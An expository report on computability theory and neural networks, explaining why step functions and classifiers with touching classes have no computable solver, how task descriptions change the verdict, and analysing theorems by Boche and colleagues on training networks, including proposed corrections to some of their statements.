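# When computability theory rules out guaranteed correct answers from neural networks, and how the description of the task changes the verdict

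## Solving a task with guaranteed error on a digital computer

Computability theory separates the tasks some algorithm can solve from those no algorithm can solve, however much time and memory it has. It dates from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined precisely what an algorithm is. In recent years mathematicians have applied it to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots. They have proved that for certain tasks, no program running on a digital computer, including a neural network, can return an answer within a stated error of the truth for every input.

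In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) proved some of these results and drew consequences for the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, but cautioned that the impossibilities "heavily rely on the ground truth descriptions" of the task. By a ground-truth description they mean the mathematical statement of a problem from which someone would write an algorithm. One description can lead to an impossibility proof while another, of what a user would call the same problem, does not. If they are right, nobody can check the claim that "no algorithm can classify these images reliably" until someone defines the images, the classes, the reliability and the machine.

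### The network, the task and the machine

A feedforward neural network, the kind these results mostly deal with, is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers (the weights), adds a list of further numbers (the biases) and passes every entry of the result through a fixed activation function, written σ. The last layer leaves out σ. If layer ℓ computes T_ℓ(x) = A_ℓ x + b_ℓ before the activation, a network of L layers is the function

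T_L ∘ σ ∘ T_(L−1) ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T_1

where ∘ means "applied after". A tiny network with one input, two units in the middle and one output has four weights and three biases, so seven numbers fix it completely. Training is the search for good values of these numbers, usually from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. When the search ends the numbers stay put, and what remains is an ordinary function. It then serves as a *solver*, an algorithm that returns an answer for each instance of a task.

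A ground-truth description must specify which inputs are allowed, how they are represented for the machine, which output is correct for each, and how large an error the user will tolerate. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of image classification, where a pixel's brightness may be any real number from 0 to 256 or only a whole number in that range. A person looking at the pictures would notice no difference, but the two tasks are very different mathematically. The guarantee discussed throughout this report is *error control*, which means that a solver keeps its answer within an error bound chosen in advance on every allowed input.

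The machine must be specified separately from the task. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, argue that an algorithm's limits can be judged only relative to a model of computing. They compare the standard model of digital computers with the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, an idealized device that stores and compares real numbers exactly. Unless stated otherwise, "no algorithm" means no algorithm on a digital computer.

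### Numbers and functions within a digital machine's reach

The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on a tape of unlimited length. It idealizes a real computer by ignoring limits of time and memory. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out whatever any digital computer can, so no laptop or data centre can do a task that a Turing machine can't. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) points out that such a machine can therefore compute only with rational numbers (fractions). Numbers like π, whose digits never end or repeat, have to be represented in some other way.

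Real numbers enter a digital computer as approximations with known error. A real number x is *computable* if some program, given k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, prints a fraction r_k that differs from x by at most 2^-k. The sequence r_1, r_2, r_3, … is a *representation* of x. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024), the preprint of the paper on computing models, uses this definition and illustrates it with π. The fraction 22/7 can fill the first nine places of a representation of π, because it misses π by about 0.0013 and 2^-9 is about 0.0020. The fraction 355/113 can fill the next twelve. Continuing forever requires a rule, and *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) recounts that Turing used the series π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The error after any number of terms is less than the next term, so a program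 can work out in advance how many terms a given k requires.

A function f is *computable* (in full, Borel-Turing computable) if a single program turns any representation of an input x into a representation of f(x). For example, to compute 2x to within 2^-k, the program reads the fraction r_(k+1) and doubles it, which doubles the error from 2^-(k+1) to the permitted 2^-k. In general, a user names an error bound, and the program determines how accurately it needs the input, reads the representation that far, and stops with an answer inside the bound. The same number has many representations, and the answer must depend only on the number, not on which representation the program reads. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok base their definition of algorithmic transparency on this independence.

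Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur presented a weaker definition of a computable function in a seminar in Lviv in January 1937. Call a sequence of real numbers computable if one program can approximate any member, given its position n and the accuracy k. A function is *Banach-Mazur computable* if it turns every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. Every computable function has this property, but the converse is false, a proof Avigad and Brattka credit to Oliver Aberth. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, the journal version of the classification paper, call this the weakest definition in common use, so a function that is not Banach-Mazur computable is not computable under the stricter definitions either.

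For yes-or-no questions, a set is *decidable* if some program determines, for every input, whether the input belongs to the set. It is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms exactly the members but may run forever on other inputs. The best-known set that is semi-decidable but not decidable is the *halting set*, the set of programs that eventually stop. Running a program until it stops confirms that it belongs to the set, but Turing's work showed that no program can decide the set.

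If a program H could determine, for every program, whether it stops, one could use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if p stops, and stop if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok point out that this result and its generalization by H. Gordon Rice rule out a fully automatic correctness checker for conventional software. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct, and people do so in practice.

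### A step function that no program can compute

Let f(x) = 1 if x is greater than 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The task of reporting whether a number is positive is simple to state, but no program on a Turing machine can compute f to within an error of 1/3 for every computable real number x, when x is supplied through a representation.

To prove it, we number all programs 1, 2, 3, … and assign a real number x_n to each program n. If program n stops at step k, x_n = 2^-k. If it never stops, x_n = 0.

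1. Every x_n is computable. To find x_n to within 2^-m, run program n for m steps. If it stops at some step k along the way, print 2^-k, which is exactly right. If it is still running, print 0. In that case x_n is either 0 or some 2^-k with k greater than m, so the printed 0 misses it by less than 2^-m. The same recipe works for all n, so the x_n also form a computable sequence.
2. Suppose now that a program computes f to within 1/3. Feed it the representation of x_n from step 1.
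3. If program n stops, then x_n is positive, f(x_n) = 1, and the answer must be at least 2/3. If program n never stops, then f(x_n) = 0 and the answer can be at most 1/3.
4. Looking at the answer therefore settles whether program n stops. Since this works for every n, it decides the halting set, which is impossible.

Because the x_n form a computable sequence, the argument also shows that f is not even Banach-Mazur computable. Giving the solver the program that generates the fractions instead of the fractions would not help, because n is already a complete description of x_n.

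Step 4 means only that no single program is right for all n. For any one n, the correct value is 0 or 1, so either "print 0" or "print 1" is a correct program.

A different argument reaches the same conclusion without the halting set and makes it clearer what goes wrong. A would-be solver given the input 0, represented by the fractions 0, 0, 0, …, must stop at some point with an answer of at most 1/3, having read, say, the first N fractions. The number 2^-N can be represented by N zeros followed by 2^-N forever, since 0 is within 2^-k of 2^-N for every k up to N. Given this input, the solver reads the same N zeros and prints the same answer, which is wrong because 2^-N is positive and the correct answer is 1.

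The same argument applies to any function with a jump. A program that must answer after reading finitely many fractions cannot distinguish an input from its closest neighbours, so a computable function cannot change its value abruptly. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) attributes the theorem that every computable real function is continuous to Émile Borel, who argued for it in 1912 without a formal definition of an algorithm. Mazur later proved that Banach-Mazur computable functions are also continuous on the computable numbers.

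Continuity is necessary but not sufficient. One counterexample comes from running all programs side by side and adding 2^-n to a running total whenever program number n stops. The totals are exact fractions that only rise, and they approach a limit. The limit is not computable, because anyone who could approximate it to any requested accuracy could work out which programs halt. Ernst Specker published a construction of this sort in 1949. The constant function whose value is this limit is continuous, but no program computes it. Differentiating a computable function can also give an uncomputable one, even when the derivative is continuous. Avigad and Brattka cite a theorem of John Myhill that such a function exists on the interval from 0 to 1.

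*Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) describes the computable functions on the interval from −1 to 1 as "basically every function of interest". This is fair for continuous functions that people write down with a formula. But the step function is not computable, and a task that ends in a decision (ill or healthy, brake or drive on) involves a step. Boche and colleagues argue in their classification paper that the same obstruction arises in general when classes touch.

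### The same step under other descriptions

The task becomes trivial if the inputs to f are instead given as exact fractions, each with its sign, numerator and denominator written out. A program checks whether the numerator is zero and, if it is not, checks the sign.

Every x_n in the proof is itself a fraction, either 0 or some 2^-k. The function and the numbers on which every solver failed are the same as before, and only the form in which the solver receives the numbers has changed. Writing x_n as a fraction would require knowing whether program n stops, so the hard part of the task is now the conversion from one form to the other, and whoever supplies the exact fractions has already done it. Turing met a related problem. He first defined computable numbers by their binary digits and had to publish a correction in 1937. No general procedure computes a number's digits from its approximations.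 If these begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, a later one may fall just above or just below 1/2, and the first digit depends on which. Avigad and Brattka note that defining computable numbers by digits or by approximations nonetheless gives the same set of numbers. The two definitions differ in effect only when a number is the input to a computation, as it is for every solver.

The verdict depends just as much on which inputs are allowed and what counts as solving the task. If we keep the representations but exclude the input 0, f is computable. The program reads r_1, r_2, r_3, … until some r_k is further from 0 than its possible error 2^-k. Then r_k has the same sign as x. Rice proved the general version, that a program can always determine which of two unequal computable numbers is larger, although no program can decide whether two computable numbers are equal. If 0 is allowed again, the same procedure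 still confirms every positive input but runs forever on 0. The set of positive numbers is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable, like the halting set.

The impossibility also depends on the tolerated error. The proof works for any error below 1/2, but at 1/2 a program that prints 1/2 for every input meets the requirement, though its answers are useless. Changing the machine also removes the impossibility, since a BSS machine evaluates f with one comparison.

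### Two kinds of failure

Boche and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. A task suffers from *Type 1 failure* if no computable solver for it exists, as with the step function on representations. It suffers from *Type 2 failure* if, for any learning algorithm, there is an instance for which the algorithm does not produce a correct solver, whichever dataset drawn from that instance it receives. This can happen even when a correct computable solver exists for each instance. Type 1 failure implies Type 2 failure, since no algorithm can learn a solver that does not exist, so Type 2 is a separate problem only when a solver does exist.

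The halting problem is a simple example of the second kind. For each n, either "print 0" or "print 1" correctly reports whether program n stops, so every instance has a correct solver, and a very short one. But no algorithm can choose correctly between the two programs for every n.

The wording of Type 1 failure changed between versions. In the 2024 preprint, Boche and colleagues wrote that for any algorithm there is an instance to which it "provides an incorrect solution". In the 2025 journal version, the algorithm "is not guaranteed to provide a correct solution". The later wording is weaker than it needs to be, because if f is not computable, every program that attempts to compute it fails on some representation of some input. The earlier wording leaves out one way of failing, since the fractions the program produces may never settle on any number, rather than settling on the wrong one.

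Neither version implies that failures are frequent. Suppose a program reads r_50, prints 1 if r_50 exceeds 2^-50, and prints 0 otherwise. When it prints 1, x must be positive. When it prints 0, x is at most 2^-49, so the program can be wrong only for positive inputs no larger than 2^-49, which is less than 2 × 10^-15. Type 1 failure means that no program that answers every input can be correct on all of them. Whether inputs ever fall in the range where this program can be wrong depends on their source, which computability theory does not address.

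### Why a finished network is computable

Boche and colleagues observe that a neural network is a computable function if its weights and biases are computable numbers and its activation function is computable. The proof tracks the error through each operation. Adding two numbers to within 2^-k requires knowing each to within 2^-(k+1). Multiplying requires somewhat more accuracy, depending on the size of the factors. The widely used activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged, never increases an error. A program can therefore work backwards from the last layer to the first to find how accurately it needs the input. Any network trained on a digital machine meets the condition on the weights, because a learning algorithm running on such a machine can only produce computable numbers.

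The doubt is therefore about whether the network matches the true function, not whether a computer can run it. Suppose the two middle units of the seven-parameter network from earlier compute 1000x and 1000x − 1, both results pass through ReLU, and the network subtracts the second from the first. It then returns 0 for x at or below 0 and 1 for x at or above 0.001, matching the step function. Between those points its output rises in a straight line, so at x = 0.0001 it returns 0.1 when the correct value is 1. Any computer can evaluate this network to any accuracy, but doing so doesn't reduce the error at 0.0001, because the network itself represents the wrong function. Replacing 1000 with a million narrows the interval where the network is wrong, but some such interval remains however large the number is.

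A network used for classification usually also has a final, discontinuous rule that converts its continuous output into a class. Boche and colleagues attribute the Type 1 failure of classification to this rule and find no such obstacle in the continuous network before it.

### Not computable, or only slow

In 1912, Borel distinguished whether a method exists from how fast it is. In defining computable numbers, he wrote that he would "leave aside the practical length of operations", provided each one ends in finite time. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining computable numbers and then, separately, polynomial-time computable ones, for which the work may grow only moderately with the accuracy requested.

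Turing's series for π converges slowly, but it still shows that π is computable. Fifty binary places require more than 10^15 terms, so nobody would compute π this way. The step function with 0 forbidden is also computable but can be slow. For an input near 2^-1000, the program must read about a thousand fractions before it can answer. It always answers eventually, but no single time limit covers all inputs.

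Some results on training neural networks concern how long a computation takes, and they are easy to confuse with results on whether any algorithm can do the task at all. Work going back to the 1990s established that training certain small architectures is NP-complete. Exhaustive search solves NP-complete problems, but no known method stays fast as the problems grow. Boche and colleagues list this result under "hardness", apart from their own theorems. Better hardware makes larger NP-complete problems feasible, but it can't make the step function computable on representations. A solver given the input 0 can read a thousand fractions, or 10^15, and still be unable to rule out a small positive number.

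## Classifying inputs when the classes touch

A classifier resembles the step function, but it may have more than two values and its inputs may have many coordinates. Boche and colleagues model it as a function f that assigns each point of a domain D to one of C classes, numbered 1 to C. Each point in D is a list of d real numbers. For a greyscale image of h by w pixels, d is h × w, and D is the set of all such lists with entries between 0 and 255. Only points with computable coordinates count as inputs here, because a digital solver receives each coordinate through a representation.

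Many classifiers compare a number with a threshold. *Computability Models* (2022) lists the tests =, < and > as not computable when the numbers are given as approximations. Excluding the inputs for which such a test cannot be decided can make a classifier computable, as excluding 0 did for the step function.

### Confirming each class separately

By Proposition 3.3 in the classification paper, f is computable exactly when every class is semi-decidable in D, meaning that each class has a program that confirms all its members and no other inputs in D. Boche and colleagues call the equivalence immediate, and the proof is short in both directions.

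1. Suppose a program computes f. Ask it for f(x) to within 1/4. Since f(x) is a whole number, rounding the answer gives the class exactly. To confirm membership in class i, check whether the result is i.
2. Suppose each class has a confirming program. Run all C of them on x side by side, one step of each in turn. Since x belongs to exactly one class, exactly one program will eventually confirm it. Print the number of that class.

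The proof requires that a program never confirm a non-member. Under the paper's formal definition, which is looser, a set A is semi-decidable if some computable function, on some domain that contains A, equals 1 on A and 0 on the rest of that domain. Taken literally, this makes every set semi-decidable, since the domain can be A itself and the function can be the constant 1. Boche and colleagues also describe semi-decidability in terms of Turing machines that identify members correctly, and the proposition needs that version.

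The halting set shows how a class can fail the test. Let D be the whole numbers, each encoding a program. Class 1 contains the programs that halt, and class 2 contains those that never halt. Class 1 is semi-decidable, but class 2 is not, because otherwise the procedure in step 2 would decide the halting set. So f is not computable, even though any two distinct inputs are at least one unit apart.

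### From a gap to a shared border

A simpler reason a classifier on real numbers can fail is that the classes come too close together. In an example from Boche and colleagues, the classes are far enough apart. Class 1 is (0,1), meaning all numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Class 2 is (2,3), and D contains nothing else. The program can classify an input by checking whether it is above or below 1.5. It needs only one fraction, r_1, which is within 1/2 of the input and is therefore below 1.5 for everything in class 1 and above 1.5 for everything in class 2.

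If class 2 is moved closer to class 1, so that it starts at 1.001, the program can compare r_11 with 1.0005, since 2^-11 is about 0.00049. If class 2 starts at 1, so that the classes are (0,1) and (1,2), no fixed accuracy is enough, because both classes contain inputs arbitrarily close to 1. But f is still computable. Since 1 is not in D, the program can keep reading approximations until some r_k shows which side of 1 the input is on, as it did for the step function without 0.

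No solver can classify every input correctly once the domain includes 1. If 1 belongs to class 1, the classes are (0,1] and (1,2), and the step-function argument applies at 1. Any solver that is correct at 1 is then wrong for some slightly larger input. If 1 belongs to class 2 instead, such a solver is wrong for some slightly smaller input.

According to Proposition 3.5 of Boche and colleagues, f is already not computable if two classes are at distance zero, meaning that they contain points arbitrarily close to each other. The same claim appears as Theorem 3.1 in their paper on the AI Act. It is false as worded, because the classes (0,1) and (1,2) are at distance zero and the program above classifies every input correctly. Both papers present the claim as a summary of earlier remarks and give no separate proof.

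A corrected version is that f is not computable if D contains an input x and, arbitrarily close to x, inputs from other classes.

1. Choose a representation of x in which each r_k misses x by at most 2^-(k+1), half of what the definition permits.
2. A solver must print the class of x after reading some N of these fractions.
3. Choose an input y from another class within 2^-(N+1) of x. For k up to N, r_k misses y by at most 2^-(k+1) + 2^-(N+1), which is no more than 2^-k. The N fractions are therefore also a valid beginning for a representation of y.
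4. Given that representation, the solver prints the class of x for y, which is wrong.

The correction changes little for domains without holes, the kind Boche and colleagues mostly have in mind. But it means that a distance of zero between the classes, by itself, rules out only a single fixed accuracy that would work for every input.

### Domains in one piece

The set of all h by w images contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a picture of a cat can fade into a picture of a dog through blends that are all allowed inputs. Boche and colleagues state that on such a connected domain, the classifier f is computable only if it is constant, meaning that it puts every input in the same class.

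Repeated halving proves this. Suppose a program computes f, and two inputs a and b belong to different classes. The program can classify the midpoint of the line between them. The midpoint's class must differ from a's or b's, so one half of the line has ends in different classes. Keeping that half and repeating the process gives segments that shrink to a single point p, which is computable because the procedure approximates it to any desired precision. Every segment has at least one end whose class differs from p's, so inputs from other classes lie arbitrarily close to p. The corrected proposition therefore rules out such a program.

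Boche and colleagues argue instead from continuity. Computable functions are continuous, but a classifier with several classes on a connected domain must jump somewhere. This argument has a gap, because the inputs are computable numbers and the jump may fall at an uncomputable one. Braverman and Cook (2008) point out in *Computing over the Reals* that there are only countably many programs, so almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If class 1 contains the inputs below an uncomputable number c and class 2 those above it, the classifier does not jump at any input. Repeatedly halving an interval around c shows that no program can compute this classifier either. Such a program could identify the half containing c at each step, and the intervals would shrink to c, so it could be used to compute an uncomputable number.

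Image classifiers in use return a label for every image they receive. This is consistent with the result, partly because they work on pixel grids, which are a different domain. But the result also constrains programs that read representations of inputs. If such a program always stops with a label, and the label is not always the same, then for some input the label depends on which representation the program reads. Otherwise the program would compute a classifier that the result rules out.

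The failure can also return when a class is added for unfamiliar inputs. Boche and colleagues note that many applications need to identify inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as distorted images or new kinds of objects. They model this by enlarging D to a connected domain and assigning the added inputs to an extra class, C + 1. In the example with (0,1) and (2,3), the enlarged domain is (0,3) and class 3 is [1,2]. One fraction was enough for the original task, but the new one has no computable solver, since 1 belongs to class 3 and the inputs just below it belong to class 1. A program can still classify every input except 1 and 2. Based on this example and the propositions, they call Type 1 failure "unavoidable in sufficiently general classification problems".

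### How much a failure at the border matters

In the AI Act paper, Boche and colleagues write that strict separation "typically does not occur in practice", because the tasks come from continuous processes. They conclude that nobody can give performance guarantees for common classification problems. They do not measure how far apart the classes lie in any dataset. How much their conclusion matters in practice depends on what happens near the border between classes.

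Allowing a small numerical error does not help here, just as it did not help with the step function. Boche and colleagues observe that if an approximation is off by less than 1/2, rounding it gives the exact label. Larger tolerances make little sense because the class numbers are arbitrary, and renumbering the classes would change which mistakes count as small.

Limiting where the errors occur is more useful. In an appendix, Boche and colleagues describe recursive approximability, which requires an algorithm, given n, to decide membership correctly except on a set of size less than 2^-n. On that set it must still stop but may be wrong. The program that judged the step function from r_50 alone worked this way. For the classes (0,1] and (1,2), comparing r_(n+2) with 1 confines the errors to an interval of length 2^-(n+1) around 1. Boche and colleagues do not pursue this approach because it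 lacks an established algorithmic theory and because it measures failure over the whole domain, while they want a guarantee for the particular input given.

The choice of measure also matters. Let class 1 be the fractions between 0 and 1, and class 2 all other numbers in that range. A program that always prints class 2 is wrong only on a set of total length zero, but that set includes every fraction. An average over random inputs is also a poor guide when an opponent can search for inputs near a border, because errors that are rare by chance can then become common. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) describes trained networks that misclassify inputs after changes too small for people to see or hear. Those errors arise because the network has put its border in the wrong place, which is a separate problem from computability.

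For physical quantities, measurement error usually limits classification more than computability does. Suppose a system must report whether a car is driving faster than 50 km/h, using a radar accurate to within 1 km/h. Cars at 49.8 and 50.2 km/h can both produce a reading of 50. No method can tell the two cars apart using that reading alone, even one that calculates with exact real numbers. Computability theory sets this limit aside by assuming that the solver can always get a better approximation.

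The speed limit has a sharp border by definition, but for a label such as "cat", nobody has written down a function f that assigns every possible image to exactly one class. People would disagree about some of the blends between cat and dog, and probably no fact settles where the cats end. If those blends have no correct label, a solver cannot get them wrong, and the impossibility proof does not apply to the task as users understand it. A guarantee of correctness does not apply to that task either, so anyone who wants to prove that a classifier is always right about cats must first define f. If the definition draws a sharp border through the full box of images, the proof applies again.

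### Margins, border zones and silence

The simplest repair is to require a margin, meaning that D contains no inputs within some distance of a border. Braverman and Cook make a similar point about division and the tangent function, which are easy to compute on any closed region that excludes the points where they blow up, but get harder as the input approaches those points. Bastounis and colleagues build a margin into their data to exclude pathological cases, where a tiny change to an input could change its class. They use finite sets of points that lie at least 2δ apart, with the correct class staying the same within δ of each point. In their main theorem, the randomly drawn training and validation sets have such a margin with high probability, but the guaranteed margin shrinks with the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling both sets divides it by 16.

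Separating the classes by a margin leaves no guarantee for inputs inside the margin, and the solver cannot reliably check whether an input lies outside it. Such a check would add "inside the margin" as another class, which makes the domain connected again. If the program that separates (0,1) from (2,3) receives the input 1.4, it prints one of the two classes without any warning. A margin is also not enough by itself, because some program must be able to determine which side of the gap an input lies on. In the halting set example, no program can do this even though the classes are a full unit apart.

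Another fix keeps every input but accepts either label near the border. For (0,1] and (1,2), let both labels count as correct within 0.001 of 1. A program can then read r_10, which differs from the input by less than 0.001, and print class 1 if r_10 is at most 1 and class 2 otherwise. It always stops and is always right outside the border zone. This fix also works for the task with a "none of the above" class, if both neighbouring labels count as correct near 1 and near 2.

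The drawback is that, inside the zone, the program can label the same input differently depending on which approximations it reads, so two people with identical data could receive different decisions. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok define algorithmic transparency by independence from how the input is represented, so this solver does not meet their definition.

A program must also be able to locate the border. Braverman and Cook use a related idea for sets in the plane, calling a bounded set computable if some program can draw it on a screen at any magnification, with errors narrower than a pixel allowed. The Koch snowflake is computable in this sense, although its edge is jagged at every scale. But some Julia sets, shapes produced by repeatedly applying a formula such as z² + c, are uncomputable even when such errors are allowed.

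A program can also be allowed to give no answer. *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, by Crook, Morgan and colleagues, formalizes classifiers and learners in terms of computability. According to *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021), their work uses an extra value, ⊥, for a computation that never ends. The program never has to identify this value. If ⊥ is the correct output for the input 1, the program that waits for its approximations to move away from 1 solves the task on all of (0,2). All its labels are right, but a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether the input is on the border or close to it. Flagging doubtful inputs would require making that distinction, which is a further task.

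### Scores and labels

A typical network classifier converts the input into scores, usually one for each class, and then applies a final rule that picks the class with the highest score. A program can calculate every score to any accuracy, but the rule's output changes abruptly where the two highest scores are equal, and the program cannot confirm a tie however accurately it calculates them. Boche and colleagues therefore locate the Type 1 failure in the rule.

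The seven-parameter network that imitated the step function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.001. Adding the rule "class 2 if the output exceeds 1/2, otherwise class 1" produces a classifier that jumps at x = 0.0005, so the classifier is not computable even though the network is. Choosing another threshold between 0 and 1 only moves the jump. Bastounis and colleagues also found instability with or without a final threshold. For the functions and data distributions in their theorem, networks of any fixed size that are accurate on the samples still misclassify inputs very close to some of them.

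A program that reports the scores and leaves out the final rule can therefore control its error, provided the ground-truth description specifies the correct scores. If the description contains only labels, accuracy means only that the calculated score is close to the network's exact score. Boche and colleagues discuss one possible correct score in their appendix, the distance from the input to a class. For the class (0,1] and inputs x in (0,2), this distance is 0 when x ≤ 1 and x − 1 when x > 1, and a program can compute it to any accuracy. The distance shows how close an input is to the class, but not always whether the input belongs to it, because an estimate near 0 is consistent with an input in the class and with one just outside it.

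Even the distance to a set is not always computable. Boche and colleagues note that the distance to a set of whole numbers is computable exactly when the set is decidable, so no program can compute distances to the halting set. Where the distance is computable, a car that must either brake or drive on still needs a rule for turning that distance into a decision. That rule reintroduces the jump at the border, unless either decision is acceptable near it.

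## Training a network when a correct one exists

Even when a task has a computable solver, training may fail to find one. Boche and colleagues study this Type 2 failure without noise. Someone picks a network Φ with computable weights and biases (together called "weights" below) and reveals only its architecture, meaning the number of units in each layer. A training algorithm Γ receives n samples, each an input x with the output Φ(x), and returns weights for the same architecture. It succeeds if the network with these weights computes the same function as Φ.

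### The order of choices in Theorem 3.7

Theorem 3.7 of Boche and colleagues covers networks with at least one hidden layer and at least three units in the first one. The inputs come from a bounded domain that contains at least a small ball. The activation function must be computable, have limited steepness and not be a straight line, as is true of ReLU. Under these conditions, for every algorithm, every number of samples n and every distance ε, there is a network Φ such that, whichever n samples of Φ the algorithm receives, it returns weights more than ε away from those of every network that computes the same function as Φ. The theorem considers all such networks because different weights can give the same function, for example when two hidden units are swapped.

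By Corollary 3.9, no algorithm can recover every function Φ exactly, even if it only has to succeed on one favourable set of samples for each Φ.

In this statement, the network Φ is chosen after the algorithm and the number of samples n, so it can be one on which the algorithm fails. No single network is unlearnable, since for any given Φ there is an algorithm that ignores the data and prints the weights of Φ. The samples are chosen last, by someone who may know Φ and pick the n most revealing inputs, and according to the theorem the algorithm still fails. The result would be unsurprising if the samples were fixed before the network, because n samples chosen in advance can always miss something that happens between them.

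### Low spikes that need large weights

The theorem depends on functions with small outputs that only networks with large weights can compute. On one input, three ReLU units can produce a spike at a point a:

g_k(x) = k·ReLU(x − a + 1/k²) − 2k·ReLU(x − a) + k·ReLU(x − a − 1/k²)

For k = 100, the spike is 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide, and its sides have slope 100. A three-unit network with no weight larger than A in size has slope at most 3A², so a three-unit network that computes g_k must have a weight of size at least √(k/3). As k grows, the outputs of g_k shrink towards 0 while the required weights grow without limit. For general architectures, Boche and colleagues use a theorem of Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender to establish that such functions exist.

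A short proof of Theorem 3.7 follows, provided that the algorithm accepts all real numbers as data.

1. A computable algorithm is a continuous function of its data, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set is bounded. So there is a number B that the returned weights never exceed in size, as long as the sampled inputs lie in D and the outputs lie between −1 and 1.
2. Choose k so large that every network computing g_k has a weight larger than B + ε.
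3. Whichever n samples of g_k the algorithm receives, including samples taken on the spike itself, it returns weights no larger than B, which are more than ε away from any correct ones.

The proof printed by Boche and colleagues, in both the preprint and the journal version, uses a different argument and has two gaps. It compares two networks with nearly equal outputs at the same inputs and concludes that the algorithm must return nearly the same weights for both. This assumes that one bound on the change in the data works for all datasets, which continuity alone does not guarantee. The proof also uses the same inputs for both networks, although the theorem allows a separate choice of inputs for each. The approach works if the inputs are fixed before the network is chosen, because continuity at a single dataset, the one with all outputs equal to 0, is then enough.

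### Samples that spell out the answer

Boche and colleagues require the algorithm to work only on computable numbers. Step 1 above can then fail, because a computable function defined only on the computable numbers between 0 and 1 can be unbounded.

To construct one, run all programs in parallel. When program number j prints its fraction number j + 3, add an interval that extends 2^-(j+2) to either side of that fraction. Every computable number lies inside some interval, but the intervals' total length is at most 1/2, so no finite number of them covers the range from 0 to 1. Let h_m(x) be the sum, over the first m intervals to appear, of how deep x lies inside each, counting 0 if x is outside. Then let f(x) be the sum of max(0, 1 − m·h_m(x)) over m = 1, 2, 3, and so on. For a computable x, a program eventually finds an interval containing x, and then it only has to add finitely many terms.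 But f is at least m at any point that the first m intervals leave uncovered.

A training algorithm can use f to recover the weights from the positions of the samples. It computes f of the first coordinate of the first input, rescales every other input coordinate to run from −1 to 1, multiplies each by the computed value, and returns the products as weights. For any Φ with computable weights, someone who knows Φ can choose a first coordinate where f exceeds every weight in size, then set the other coordinates so that the products equal Φ's weights. These inputs with their true outputs are a valid set of samples, and the algorithm returns Φ exactly. If Φ has N weights, this takes N + 1 coordinates, so with enough samples Theorem 3.7 and its corollary are false as worded. They become true if the algorithm must handle arbitrary real data, or if the inputs are fixed before the network is chosen.

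The theorem also fails if the weights are bounded. If every weight has absolute value at most A, the function f is unnecessary, because the algorithm can rescale the input coordinates to run from −A to A and return them as the weights. This would not normally be called learning, since whoever chooses the samples must already know the answer. If the inputs are fixed in advance, a spike between two samples can still prevent exact recovery, but the bound on the weights limits its height. If the slope is at most s and neighbouring samples are h apart, a spike that fits between them is at most sh/2 high.

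Even without a bound, missing these functions can be harmless. An algorithm that returns the zero function when the true function is g_k is off by at most 1/k at any input. Boche and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the distance between weights, and that networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

### Fitting the samples approximately

If a small error is acceptable, training on samples from a network of known architecture always succeeds in principle. Boche and colleagues prove that for every ε and n, some algorithm returns a network with an error below ε on each of the n samples, whichever computable network they came from and wherever the inputs lie. The algorithm tries every network with rational weights. For each one, it can calculate the errors to within ε/4 and stop if all the results are below 3ε/4. The search always ends because rational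 weights can come arbitrarily close to those of the original network.

The search is not a computable function in the strict sense, because a calculated error close to 3ε/4 can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how the data are represented. The same data can therefore lead to different networks, all of which fit.

The search is also too slow to be practical. For the seven-parameter network from earlier, suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1 and the search uses steps of 2^-10. There are about 2^77 combinations, or 1.5 × 10^23. Trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly five million years, and networks in use have far more than seven parameters. Boche and colleagues say that their algorithm is only for theoretical analysis, and they leave open whether practical algorithms can have similar guarantees. They also point out that fitting the samples achieves little,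 since a program could store the n samples in a table and look up the answers.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to inputs near the samples, if no entry in the hidden network's weight matrices is larger than a known bound. This bound limits how quickly the hidden network's output can change with its input, and the weights of the network that the search returns give a similar limit for that network. If the two networks nearly agree at a sample, they therefore nearly agree close to it. The algorithm can calculate how far the guarantee extends by dividing the remaining error allowance by the combined steepness of the two networks. Boche and colleagues bound the steepness by a constant times the largest weight. For a network with L layers, however, steepness can grow as the L-th power of the largest weight, so the guaranteed distance may be much smaller than their formula gives, but the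 argument still works.

The samples must lie close together everywhere to cover the whole domain. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, even a grid with two brightness values per pixel contains 2^784 images, about 10^236. So the theorem's version of the task, unlike the original, is possible in principle, but it needs more samples than anyone could collect. Boche and colleagues mention work by Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, who found similarly rapid growth in the number of samples needed to learn an existing network accurately.

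### Looking for the best fit

Both positive results assume that some network of the given architecture fits the data. With real data, nobody knows in advance whether one does, and if no network fits to within ε, the search may never end. Training usually aims instead for the lowest achievable loss, such as the lowest mean square error on the samples.

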